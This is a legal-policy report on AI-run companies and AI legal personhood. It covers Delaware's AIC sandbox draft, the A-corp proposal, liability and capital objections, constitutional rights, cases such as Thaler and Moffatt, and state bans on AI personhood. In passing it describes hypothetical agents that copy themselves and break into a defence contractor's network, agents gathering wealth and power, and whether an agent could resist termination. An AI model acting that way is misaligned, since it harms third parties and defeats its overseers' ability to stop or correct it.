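Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intends whatever consequences a prudent human being would have foreseen. A victim would not have to prove what was happening inside the model.

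Bayern's method would fail under this draft, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member, the operating agreement cannot change that, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But there may be a gap, since nothing in the text expressly stops an AIC from buying an ordinary LLC and then making that LLC its member. The two companies would then own each other. Officials could refuse to allow this during the trial, but legislators would need to close the gap before making the new form permanent.

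The programme would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. An applicant could ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. The agency responsible for a law could veto an exemption from it. The AIC could test its service only with other entities, a term that excludes individual human beings, so a shop like Andon Market could not take part.

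Every applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent. This probably means stopping the agent's work, since many applicants would rent a model from a developer and have no control over its weights. The Secretary of State, who would run the programme, could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law, gone beyond its approved purpose, or done something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", or was about to do so.

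The participant could appeal to a committee, which the Secretary also chairs. The committee's decision would not be open to judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act "or otherwise appealable". The same bar covers decisions on who may join the programme. Legislators could also amend or repeal the law for existing AICs, a power states have routinely kept over companies since the *Dartmouth College* case.

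Nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, 2026, according to Quinn. A legislator who worked on it expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26. Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

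### A company that tells agents apart

Arbel and colleagues want a similar entity for a different reason. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible.

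This leaves the law with two problems. The first is connecting an agent's actions to a human who can be held responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. The second, they argue, is identifying a stable AI actor with goals of its own, because people will not be able to watch every agent and the law will need to deter agents directly. They call this "thick" identity.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, but its human owners would have to disclose who they are. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and nothing would count as the company's act without it. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to order supplies but not to take out a loan.

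Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's property to produce the thick identity. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave wide powers to an agent with different goals could lose those resources. A-corps that were careless about this would eventually go bankrupt, and those that survived would behave as if they had one consistent set of goals. A fine or a damages award would then deter the agents in charge, whether or not they cared about the law, because it would take resources they wanted.

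This could work for an agent that plans years ahead, but an agent that will finish its task before any court reaches a judgment has much less to lose. The certificate is also better for identifying the company behind a contract than the one behind a crime, since an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to attach its company's certificate to the attack. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate would make it easier to punish people who run agents outside the system, but investigators would still have to find them.

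Delaware's draft does less to identify the people involved. An AIC's founding document names its member, but during the trial the member is a company, so the document need not name a human owner. The draft would also exempt from Delaware's public records law the records that participants give the state. Brensing's own proposal similarly places an AI-run operating company inside a holding company, but it requires humans to control the holding company.

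### Who would pay for the harm

The public case for the AIC comes mainly from two of its promoters, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a legal form gives courts "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach" and makes an agent's conduct traceable. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

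That is a good argument for registering agents, keeping records and requiring capital, but a weaker one for protecting the owner. Someone harmed by an agent can already try to sue whoever deployed it, and the AIC would narrow that claim. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join and that any LLC offers the same protection. But a delivery driver who runs someone over is personally liable even if the company's owners are not, and there may be no individual who is liable in that way when an AI agent causes the harm.

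Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has set out the economic objection. He points out that AI-run entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). If an owner puts $1 million into a single company and its agent causes $1 million of damage, the victim can recover everything. If the owner had divided the same money equally among 100 companies, the victim could recover only $10,000 from the one responsible. Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital does little to prevent this.

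The companies may also share a model. Insurers can pool the risks of ordinary businesses because those businesses rarely all fail at once, but a single defect in a model could cause harm through every company that uses it. Zucca argues that the developer's incentives then matter most, because only the developer can fix the model, yet under current rules it pays for only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the developer to a bank that packages its loans and sells them to investors. Regulations require such a bank to keep at least 5% of the risk, but Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay.

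He also criticizes insurance-style capital rules, which require a company to hold enough money to survive 99.5% of cases. A company that meets such a rule may gain almost nothing from preventing rarer failures. He proposes adding together the liabilities of all entities under common control, making developers liable for harm from defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay for it, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create.

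Delaware's trial would limit the splitting problem, because each innovation needs a separate application and officials can reject an applicant with too little capital. These checks might disappear if Delaware made AICs permanent and registered them as quickly as LLCs. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC into ordinary state law if the tests go well. The draft does not make the developer of a defective model pay.

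Some critics think the shield is too strong, while others doubt it would work. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it looked too generous. Jenkins (2026) asks in *Alternative Entities* why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" from liability, and notes that Ann Lipton, another law professor, questions whether the entity would provide the intended protection.

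The draft gives some support to Lipton's doubt. It allows other law to hold the member liable for the member's own conduct, which a victim could argue includes choosing an unreliable agent or ignoring its earlier mistakes. The draft also counts a violation as willful even if the violator merely should have known about it. Courts elsewhere might refuse to apply Delaware's shield, especially in a state with an exclusion statute, which declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons. The Supreme Court held in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* that a state may decline to recognise another state's companies. The draft may therefore leave owners unsure whether the shield will protect them, while still leaving victims with too little money.

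### Constitutional rights with a human owner

Suppose an AIC sells economic forecasts to banks, and its member is a company owned by humans. Another state bans AI-run companies from publishing forecasts about ballot measures, takes the AIC's customer database for its own use, and cancels the AIC's business licence without a hearing. The AIC could challenge all three actions using the three rationales that courts have accepted for corporations.

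| Right | Members' rights | Listeners' rights | The entity itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Possible, but the owners may never have seen the forecast | Strong, if readers want the forecast and a court treats it as speech | Depends on the company's purpose |
| Property | Strong, because the owners bear the loss | Not relevant | Strong |
| Due process | Strong, for the same reason | Not relevant | Strong, once the company has something to lose |

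The claims about the database and the licence would be straightforward. In the 2026 cases brought by Anthropic and Hesai, the judges asked what each company stood to lose, and their reasoning did not depend on who made the company's decisions. If the AIC owns the database, the state has taken property that ultimately belongs to human investors, and it makes no difference that an AI agent compiled it.

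Free speech claims are harder to make. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court protected the speech of an LLC whose only member was a web designer, but she designed every website herself. An AIC's owners might first learn of a forecast from the news, so it is hard to call the forecast their expression. They would also face the objection Chief Justice Taney made in *Earle*. The draft separates the member from almost everything the AIC does, and an owner who relies on that separation to avoid paying for the agent's mistakes would struggle to claim the agent's words as its own.

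The readers' interest gives the company a better argument. Justice Powell's test in *Bellotti* looks at the expression rather than the speaker, and an analysis of a ballot measure plainly passes it. The state would answer that listeners' rights require a willing speaker, and that software cannot be one. The AIC could reply that the company is the speaker and has chosen to publish through its authorised manager. A judge who shared Judge Conway's doubts in the Character.AI case might still ask whether the forecast is speech at all.

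Justice Rehnquist's rival test, based on a company's function, would be easier to apply to an AIC than to most corporations, because an AIC has to file a reasonably detailed statement of purpose and has the power to act only within that purpose. Under this test, a company formed to sell economic forecasts could defend its right to publish them, but a company formed to schedule deliveries could not campaign on a tax.

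The first real case will probably be minor, perhaps a fine for a misleading advertisement. The state's lawyer will expect to win on the facts and see no reason to argue whether an AI-run company has First Amendment rights, so the judge may assume that it does. A state that wants to avoid another *Santa Clara* would have to raise the question in that first case, even if it could win without doing so.

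### Constitutional rights without one

Suppose that the forecasting company is an LLC set up by Bayern's method, in a state whose courts have accepted that method, and that its last human member has left. The company can no longer argue from its members' rights, as most of the lawyers who won corporate rights preferred to do.

It would still own the database, and the Fourteenth Amendment protects the property of "any person". But Justice Field included corporations because human beings stood behind them, and no one stands behind this company. Compensation would go to an entity whose profits belong to nobody. If the company were dissolved and its agreement named no one to receive what was left, the money might well pass to the state that took the property. A court could still order compensation, if only because creditors and customers rely on the company's assets. The Supreme Court gave some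 support for this in *Greenwood*, where it said that a dissolved company's property survived for its creditors as well as its shareholders.

Due process rights would probably follow property rights. But a company can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, who needs instructions from a client. The operating agreement might let the software give those instructions. A lawyer who thought they were mistaken, or who wanted to discuss a settlement, would then have no human client to consult.

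The company would also be unable to bring some cases in federal court. The Supreme Court stopped basing a corporation's citizenship on that of its members in the 1840s, but in *Americold Realty Trust v. ConAgra Foods* (2016) it held that an unincorporated entity still has the citizenship of its members. An LLC with no members would seem to have no citizenship, and so could not bring an ordinary contract dispute to federal court as a dispute between citizens of different states. It could still bring a claim based on the Constitution.

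To claim free speech protection, the company would have to rely almost entirely on its readers' rights. *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the mail, helps only in part, because the foreign senders were human beings. If a court protected a memberless company's forecasts, it would be holding that speech needs no human speaker to be protected, and a lawyer could cite that holding on behalf of an AI system that has no company. Judges could avoid this by letting the banks that read the forecasts bring the case instead.

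A judge might prefer to avoid these questions by ruling that the company had already dissolved because it had no members. That ruling would settle the case on state law alone, and Delaware's draft would practically require it for an AIC.

### Could Delaware keep its decisions out of court?

The bar on judicial review is the part of the draft most likely to produce an early constitutional ruling. Its strength depends on what the committee has decided.

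A company that the committee refuses to admit would probably lose a due process challenge. Due process protects property that someone already has a legitimate claim to, and in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) the Supreme Court held that hoping to receive a benefit is not enough. The draft leaves admission to the committee's judgment, so an applicant has little more than a hope of being admitted.

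A participant that loses its place has a much better claim. It has formed a company, paid in capital and signed contracts, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that a state may not take away a licence without due process. Delaware could answer that participants knew the terms when they joined, but the Court rejected a similar argument in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). Ohio had given public employees a right to keep their jobs, and the Court held that the state could not limit the constitutional protection of that right by writing weak dismissal procedures into the same statute. Delaware's best reply is that the grounds for removal are so broad that a participant never had a secure right to stay.

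If the participant does have a protected interest, the *Mathews* test determines how much of a hearing it should get. Delaware could suspend a dangerous agent first and hear the company afterwards. But the draft does not require officials to show the company their evidence or let it respond at any stage. It leaves those details to the committee's rules and exempts the committee from the state's usual procedures. If the Secretary of State orders the suspension personally, the same official would chair the appeal. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to investigate a case and then decide it, but in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) it held that a judge could not rule on a case in which he had earlier made an important decision as prosecutor. A suspended company could argue that the Secretary is in much the same position as that judge.

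The bar would keep fewer cases out of court than its wording suggests. A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, lets people and companies sue state officials for violating the Constitution, and a state legislature cannot stop federal courts from hearing such claims. The participant could ask a federal judge to block the order until it had received a fair hearing. But it would lose the ordinary appeal, in which a court checks whether officials got the facts and state law right. The Supreme Court has not settled how much such review due process requires.

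So a court would probably leave the bar in place and order Delaware to provide notice, evidence and an impartial decision-maker. Delaware could avoid the lawsuit by writing those protections into the bill and letting someone other than the Secretary hear the appeal. With both changes, it could still suspend an agent immediately.

The member could sue in its own name, because it holds the place in the programme and has invested the money. It could also sue in the name of the AIC, which can continue lawsuits while it winds up its business. The AIC's customers would have more difficulty. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home, and the Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. People who thought the committee had admitted a dangerous company would be subject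 to the bar on review and have no strong due-process claim, though they could sue the company if it harmed them.

The AI agent could not bring the case. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. If the member accepted an order to terminate the agent, the agent could not use the company to challenge it.

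## Claims made in an AI system's own name, and statutes that bar them

An AI agent that cannot sue through the company it manages might try to sue in its own name. No American court has recognised an AI system as a legal person, and no lawsuit in an AI system's own name appears to have reached one by late 2026. The nearest precedents are a computer scientist's attempts to get patents and a copyright for his machines' work, and lawsuits that lawyers brought on behalf of animals. Four states have passed statutes that exclude AI systems from legal personhood, although nobody had asked their judges to treat an AI system as a person.

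### Stephen Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler believed that his AI system DABUS had invented two things, a fractal-shaped drinks container and a light that flashes in an unusual pattern. In 2019 he applied for American patents on both and named DABUS as the only inventor. Inventors have to swear an oath, so Thaler signed one on the machine's behalf. He also filed a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to himself.

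The Patent Office refused the applications, and the federal appeals court that hears patent cases agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented something. The Supreme Court had held in a case about torture victims that Congress normally uses that word to mean a human being, and the patent judges saw no sign that it meant anything else here. The oath also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", which supported their reading. Thaler relied on a section that allows "whoever" invents something to get a patent, but the judges said the applicant must still satisfy the rest of the act, including the definition of an inventor.

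The judges did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, which the oath requires, and noted only that nothing in the record showed that one could. They also did not decide when a human who invents something with an AI system's help can get a patent.

Thaler made a similar claim about *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a system he called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler lost again in the D.C. Circuit. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), the court considered whether a machine can be an "author" under the Copyright Act of 1976, which does not define the word.

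Judge Patricia Millett looked at what the Copyright Act assumes about authors. An author owns the copyright from the start, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's spouse and children, and a transfer needs a signature, but a machine has no lifespan, family or signature. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes Millett's conclusion that the best reading of the act makes humanity "a necessary condition for authorship".

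Companies can count as authors of work their employees create, and Thaler argued that he could likewise be the author of the machine's picture. Millett rejected this because the machine had no authorship to pass on to him, according to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*.

The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, so Congress may be free to change the rule. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because people who use AI can name themselves as authors.

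Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a work can be copyrighted if no human contributed to it in the traditional way. The justices declined without comment on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). They can still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

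These cases are limited evidence about AI personhood. Thaler was the plaintiff in both, and he wanted the patents and the copyright for himself. The judges were interpreting two statutes, so they had no reason to discuss who counts as a "person" under the Constitution. Millett's point about ownership also depends on other law. It would lose much of its force if a state let AI systems own property, although a machine would still have no lifespan or heirs.

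### A chatbot's mistake in British Columbia

Unlike Thaler, who wanted credit for what his machines had done, Air Canada tried to avoid blame for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

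In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is well known, but Air Canada may not have put its argument so boldly. Rivers called the argument remarkable, held that the chatbot was part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

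The decision does not bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones. But it shows why Air Canada could not have avoided liability just by establishing that its chatbot was a legal person. Employers generally have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work, even though employees are legal persons. Air Canada would also have needed a rule that a company is not responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

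### Whales, a macaque and an elephant

The animal cases show the procedural obstacles to a suit in an AI system's own name. In *Miles*, a federal court refused to consider a talking cat's free-speech rights, but it did so only in a footnote. Later courts have explained their reasoning more fully.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to challenge the Navy's use of powerful sonar. A party in federal court needs standing, which under the Constitution means that it has suffered or faces a real injury that the court could remedy. The Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution does not prevent Congress from letting animals sue, any more than it prevents suits in the names of corporations or ships. But none of the environmental laws in the case gave animals that right. If Congress and the president had wanted to take such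 an extraordinary step, the court wrote, "they could, and should, have said so plainly".

The ruling leaves Congress free to let AI systems sue, but it gives a judge good reason to dismiss a suit under any existing statute that does not mention them. An AI system that relied directly on the Constitution would not need a statute that mentions AI systems, but it would have to persuade the judge that it was a "person" or one of "the people".

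*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) also raised the question of who can represent a nonhuman plaintiff. A macaque had taken pictures of himself with photographer David Slater's camera, and the animal-rights group PETA sued Slater for infringing the macaque's copyright. PETA claimed to be the macaque's "next friend", someone who goes to court for a person who cannot do so alone, such as a child. A next friend must normally have a significant relationship with that person and act in their best interests. The Ninth Circuit found no such relationship between PETA and the macaque, and held that federal law does not allow next friends for animals unless Congress authorises them. It followed *Cetacean Community* in accepting that the macaque had standing under the Constitution, but ruled against him because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue.

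PETA had already settled with Slater and asked the judges to end the appeal. They refused and criticised PETA for appearing to put its own interests ahead of the macaque's. A suit on behalf of an AI system would raise the same concern. The developer has the closest relationship with the system but may also be the defendant. A user or an advocacy group could have its own reasons for suing. A judge would also have trouble finding out what the system wanted, because the developer can train it to want something else.

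State courts have their own rules on legal capacity. In *Justice v. Vercher* (2022), a guardian sued in the name of a neglected horse to make its former owner pay for its care. The Oregon Court of Appeals held that a horse has no capacity to sue, although humans could already seek the owner's punishment under the state's cruelty laws.

New York's rules gave animal advocates a better chance. State law lets one person petition on another's behalf for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone from unlawful detention. The Nonhuman Rights Project used this law to try to have Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, moved to a sanctuary. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court ruled 5–2 against Happy. The majority held that the writ protects the liberty of human beings. It worried that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, pet ownership and medical research,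 and thought the legislature should decide whether to give animals such rights.

Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out in dissent that courts had used the writ for enslaved people, married women and children when the law denied them many ordinary rights. He thought judges should ask whether Happy's confinement was unjust, without first deciding whether she was a person. Judge Jenny Rivera reasoned that if humans without full legal rights can use the writ, "so too may any other autonomous being, regardless of species". Quartz (2026) observes that this argument could extend to AI because it rests on autonomy, not biology.

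A lawyer for an AI system would certainly quote Rivera, but much of the dissents' force comes from facts about elephants. Experts had described Happy's intelligence, her social needs and the harm of keeping her in a small enclosure. It is much less clear what confinement would mean for a model that can run on thousands of computers at once, or which copy the lawyer would be trying to free. Happy also lost her case, and in January 2025 Colorado's highest court rejected a similar petition for five elephants.

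Animals usually lose because the court decides that they are not persons or cannot sue, which sets a precedent against the next claimant. The railroads also lost in the late 1880s, but their cases still gave later companies a precedent for corporate personhood. An AI system that sued in its own name today would probably lose as the animals did and set a precedent against later AI claimants.

The older corporate cases offer little help either. Banteka's statistical study of rulings since 1809 found that the grounds judges have relied on differ clearly from the theories scholars use to support personhood for AI. Banteka treats this as a warning to legislators as well as judges. Such a study is more useful for predicting how judges will use existing doctrine than for deciding whether they should change it, because many of the precedents come from a time when the only plausible candidates for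 personhood were groups of people and the things they owned.

### Four exclusion statutes

Idaho passed the first exclusion statute in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) recounts its history. The original bill, by Representative Tammy Nichols, would have denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which might have included human beings and perhaps corporations. Nichols then introduced a corrected version that narrowed "animals" to nonhuman animals and preserved the status of companies and other entities that Idaho had recognised before July 1, 2022.

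AI was a minor concern behind the bill. The farming industry had told Nichols that it was worried about rights for animals. Nichols knew of no attempt in Idaho to win personhood for anything nonhuman and called the bill "proactive". One of her examples from elsewhere was an orangutan whose legal personhood in Argentina had supposedly carried over to Florida under an agreement. Liebman found no such agreement, and an Argentine court had already set aside the ruling that the orangutan was a person.

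Utah's 2024 law forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including AI, plants, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations that an individual or another kind of person has under Utah law, so an AI system cannot be a natural or juristic person there. Future legislators can still repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

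North Dakota and Tennessee acted less directly, by changing the definition of "person" in their state codes. North Dakota's original 2023 bill would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Its sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, argued that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to strip courts and legislatures of their power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. Legislators replaced the ban with a definition before passing the bill.

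*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but Liebman argues that North Dakota's only defines the word "person" as used in other statutes. The same seems true of Tennessee's. The distinction could matter if a judge in either state had to develop the common law (law made by judges through their decisions), where no statutory definition applies. But most judges would probably take the definition as a strong sign of what the legislature wanted.

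Tennessee's bill also became narrower. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the first version defined "life" and defined a human being as a member of the species from fertilisation onward. An amendment reduced the bill to one sentence, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the meaning of "person". The law entered the state's official record as Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

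The first version combined two debates that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* also connects. The paper notes that some states deny personhood to AI but grant it to embryos, and argues that if the potential to become a person is enough for an embryo, it should also count for AI. That is a fair objection to a legislator who relies on potential, but many supporters of these laws believe that embryos are already human beings and that an AI system never will be, so they are not inconsistent.

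### Bills that go further

Legislators in eight other states have considered similar bills, according to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, which summarises a report on all twelve states. Many of the bills share nearly identical wording. Those in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven categories, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. A local vote to give a river legal rights prompted Washington's bill.

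Newer bills focus on AI, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed. Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" of state law and bar them from personhood. It would also void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. AI systems could not own property, and anything they produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them.

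That last rule could lead to new disputes, because one company may have developed a system, another deployed it and a third operated it. The liability rules are also unclear. The bill makes an AI system's "owner" or user responsible for the harm it causes, even through misuse, but holds a developer liable only for negligence or a defect. Yet it defines "owner" to include anyone who creates an AI system, which would normally include the developer, so a judge would have to decide which rule applied.

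Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar provisions on sentience, personhood and marriage. Wisconsin legislators considered a comparable bill earlier in 2026 but did not pass it. Oklahoma's House approved a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the state was not among the four that had enacted such bans by September.

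The votes suggest that removing rivers and animals broadened the appeal of these bills. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah combined voted 162 to 5 in favour, and Democrats 34 to 3 against. But Tennessee's House passed its AI-only law 93 to 2, so many Democrats there must have supported it.

### What the statutes can and cannot block

| Claim | The four enacted laws | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
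| An AI system sues in state court or owns property | Blocked in Idaho and Utah; very unlikely to succeed in North Dakota or Tennessee | Blocked |
| An AI agent manages a company | Not directly addressed | Blocked for Ohio companies; uncertain for others |
| An AI system claims a federal constitutional right | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| A developer claims that a model's output is its own speech | Unaffected | Unaffected |

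A state cannot control the meaning of "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment, because the federal Constitution overrides state law. If the U.S. Supreme Court held that an AI system had free-speech rights, a state could not use an exclusion statute to ignore them. Utah's definition, in any case, refers only to rights under Utah law.

State law could still weaken a federal claim indirectly. The Supreme Court said in *Board of Regents v. Roth* that the property protected by due process usually comes from sources other than the Constitution, such as state law. If an AI system cannot own anything in Utah, it has no property there for officials to take. The statutes therefore block one way for rights to accumulate, in which an AI system first acquires property and then claims a right to notice and a hearing.

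These statutes may also keep some AI systems out of federal court. Under the federal rules, an individual's capacity to sue depends on the law of their home state, and a corporation's on the law of the state that formed it. For most other parties, judges apply the law of the state where the court sits. A federal judge in Salt Lake City could therefore dismiss an AI system's suit because of Utah's statute, while one in San Francisco would apply California law. A lawyer with a choice of courts would probably avoid Utah. But even a judge there might hesitate to let a state rule about capacity defeat a plausible constitutional claim.

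These laws don't cover developers' claims, because corporations are already legal persons and the statutes don't change that. Ehrett considers a developer's speech claim the easiest path to AI personhood in practice, and even all the bills described here together would not close it. Reserved-power clauses were similarly weak against companies that relied on the Fourteenth Amendment.

AI-run companies are a harder case because, as Alexander and Caviola note, the enacted laws do not settle whether a non-person can run a corporation. Idaho's law preserves the status of entities recognised before July 2022, so an opponent could argue that it does not protect a new type of company designed for AI managers. Linda Halsey, cited by Liebman, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI. An AI-run company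 could answer that the ban applies to the AI agent and that the company is a separate legal person.

Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI manager in any "legal entity", not only Ohio companies. Courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it. If Delaware passed its bill for AI-run companies, an Ohio judge would have to choose between that custom and Ohio's ban. Someone who had signed a bad contract with such a company might use the ban to argue that its AI manager had no authority to sign.

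### A challenge in Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) and a Utah resident, Joel Ban, sued to overturn Utah's law. They argued that it violated the state constitution's separation of powers and guarantee of open courts because it prevented judges from recognising any right in the nonhuman entities it lists. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, quotes the complaint as calling the law "a legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions".

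The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and were asking the court to decide a political question. In May 2025 a trial judge dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling that the statute was valid.

The separation-of-powers argument is weak as a general complaint, because legislatures have always been able to replace common-law rules with statutes that judges must follow. The argument is stronger where the state constitution protects a "person", because judges have the final word on what a constitution means and an ordinary statute cannot overrule them. A claim on behalf of a particular animal or AI system would raise the constitutional issue more clearly than a general attack on the law.

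### Supporters and critics

The sponsors' most common practical argument is about liability. Representative Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, wants to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their AI systems, and argues that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Michael Froomkin, a law professor, told SAN that developers might use AI personhood to argue that they were not responsible for what they built. But he thought states could help victims more by clarifying whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the two have very different liability rules.

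The sponsors of exclusion statutes can cite *Moffatt* as a case in which a company really did try to distance itself from its chatbot. Opponents can cite it because the tribunal rejected the company's argument without needing such a statute. Exclusion statutes also do nothing about an owner who leaves an AI-run company with too little money to pay its victims, which may become the more common way to avoid liability.

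Many sponsors also give religious reasons. Claggett argues that only human beings are made in the image of God, and wants courts to make clear that "it is the human who transgressed", according to News From The States. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Pody wanted to separate AI from "God-created life", while his co-sponsor, Representative Michele Reneau, cited chatbots running for office and people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to AI companions. These deaths are a serious reason to regulate chatbots, but denying chatbots personhood will not make people less attached to them.

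The history of corporate rights offers a better argument for barring AI personhood by statute than most of the sponsors have used. In *Santa Clara*, the Supreme Court declined to hear argument on whether the Equal Protection Clause covered corporations, and later judges treated the point as settled. In Utah, the state's lawyers could cite the statute, and a judge could not simply assume that an AI system had rights under state law. Elected legislators would have to change the rule openly. This benefit doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

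Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature, though they do not propose personhood for today's language models. They are concerned with more capable agents that have goals of their own. They cite work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars behind the A-corp, suggesting that such agents might be easier to hold to account if they could own property and make contracts. A ban on every form of personhood would rule this out, even for an agent with only the rights needed to hold it to account.

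They also warn that an AI system could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and power, and that a company could copy one to create enormous numbers of voters. They would rather ban specific rights, such as voting, marriage or access to bank accounts. This would leave more room for experiments, but legislators would have to anticipate each dangerous right, and a small right granted for convenience can help its holder win another.

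The declarations that AI systems are not sentient are harder to defend. A legislature can decide who may own property, but it cannot make a machine conscious or unconscious by passing a law. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. This forecast deserves little weight because there is no agreed test for inner experience, but it does show that the answer is uncertain. A state can exclude AI from personhood without claiming to know whether it is sentient, as Idaho, Utah and Tennessee did.

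Rost also objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review, and concludes that they close the question permanently. This overstates the problem, because a later legislature can repeal any of them, which is much easier than reversing a constitutional ruling. Still, legislators rarely revisit an old law unless somebody presses them to, and AI systems cannot vote. Rost suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless renewed, or required legislators to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies reported a major change in the science. Either provision would keep the protection against careless court rulings while making legislators review the ban as the technology changes.

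## Whether rights held by AI systems would prevent shutdown, modification or monitoring

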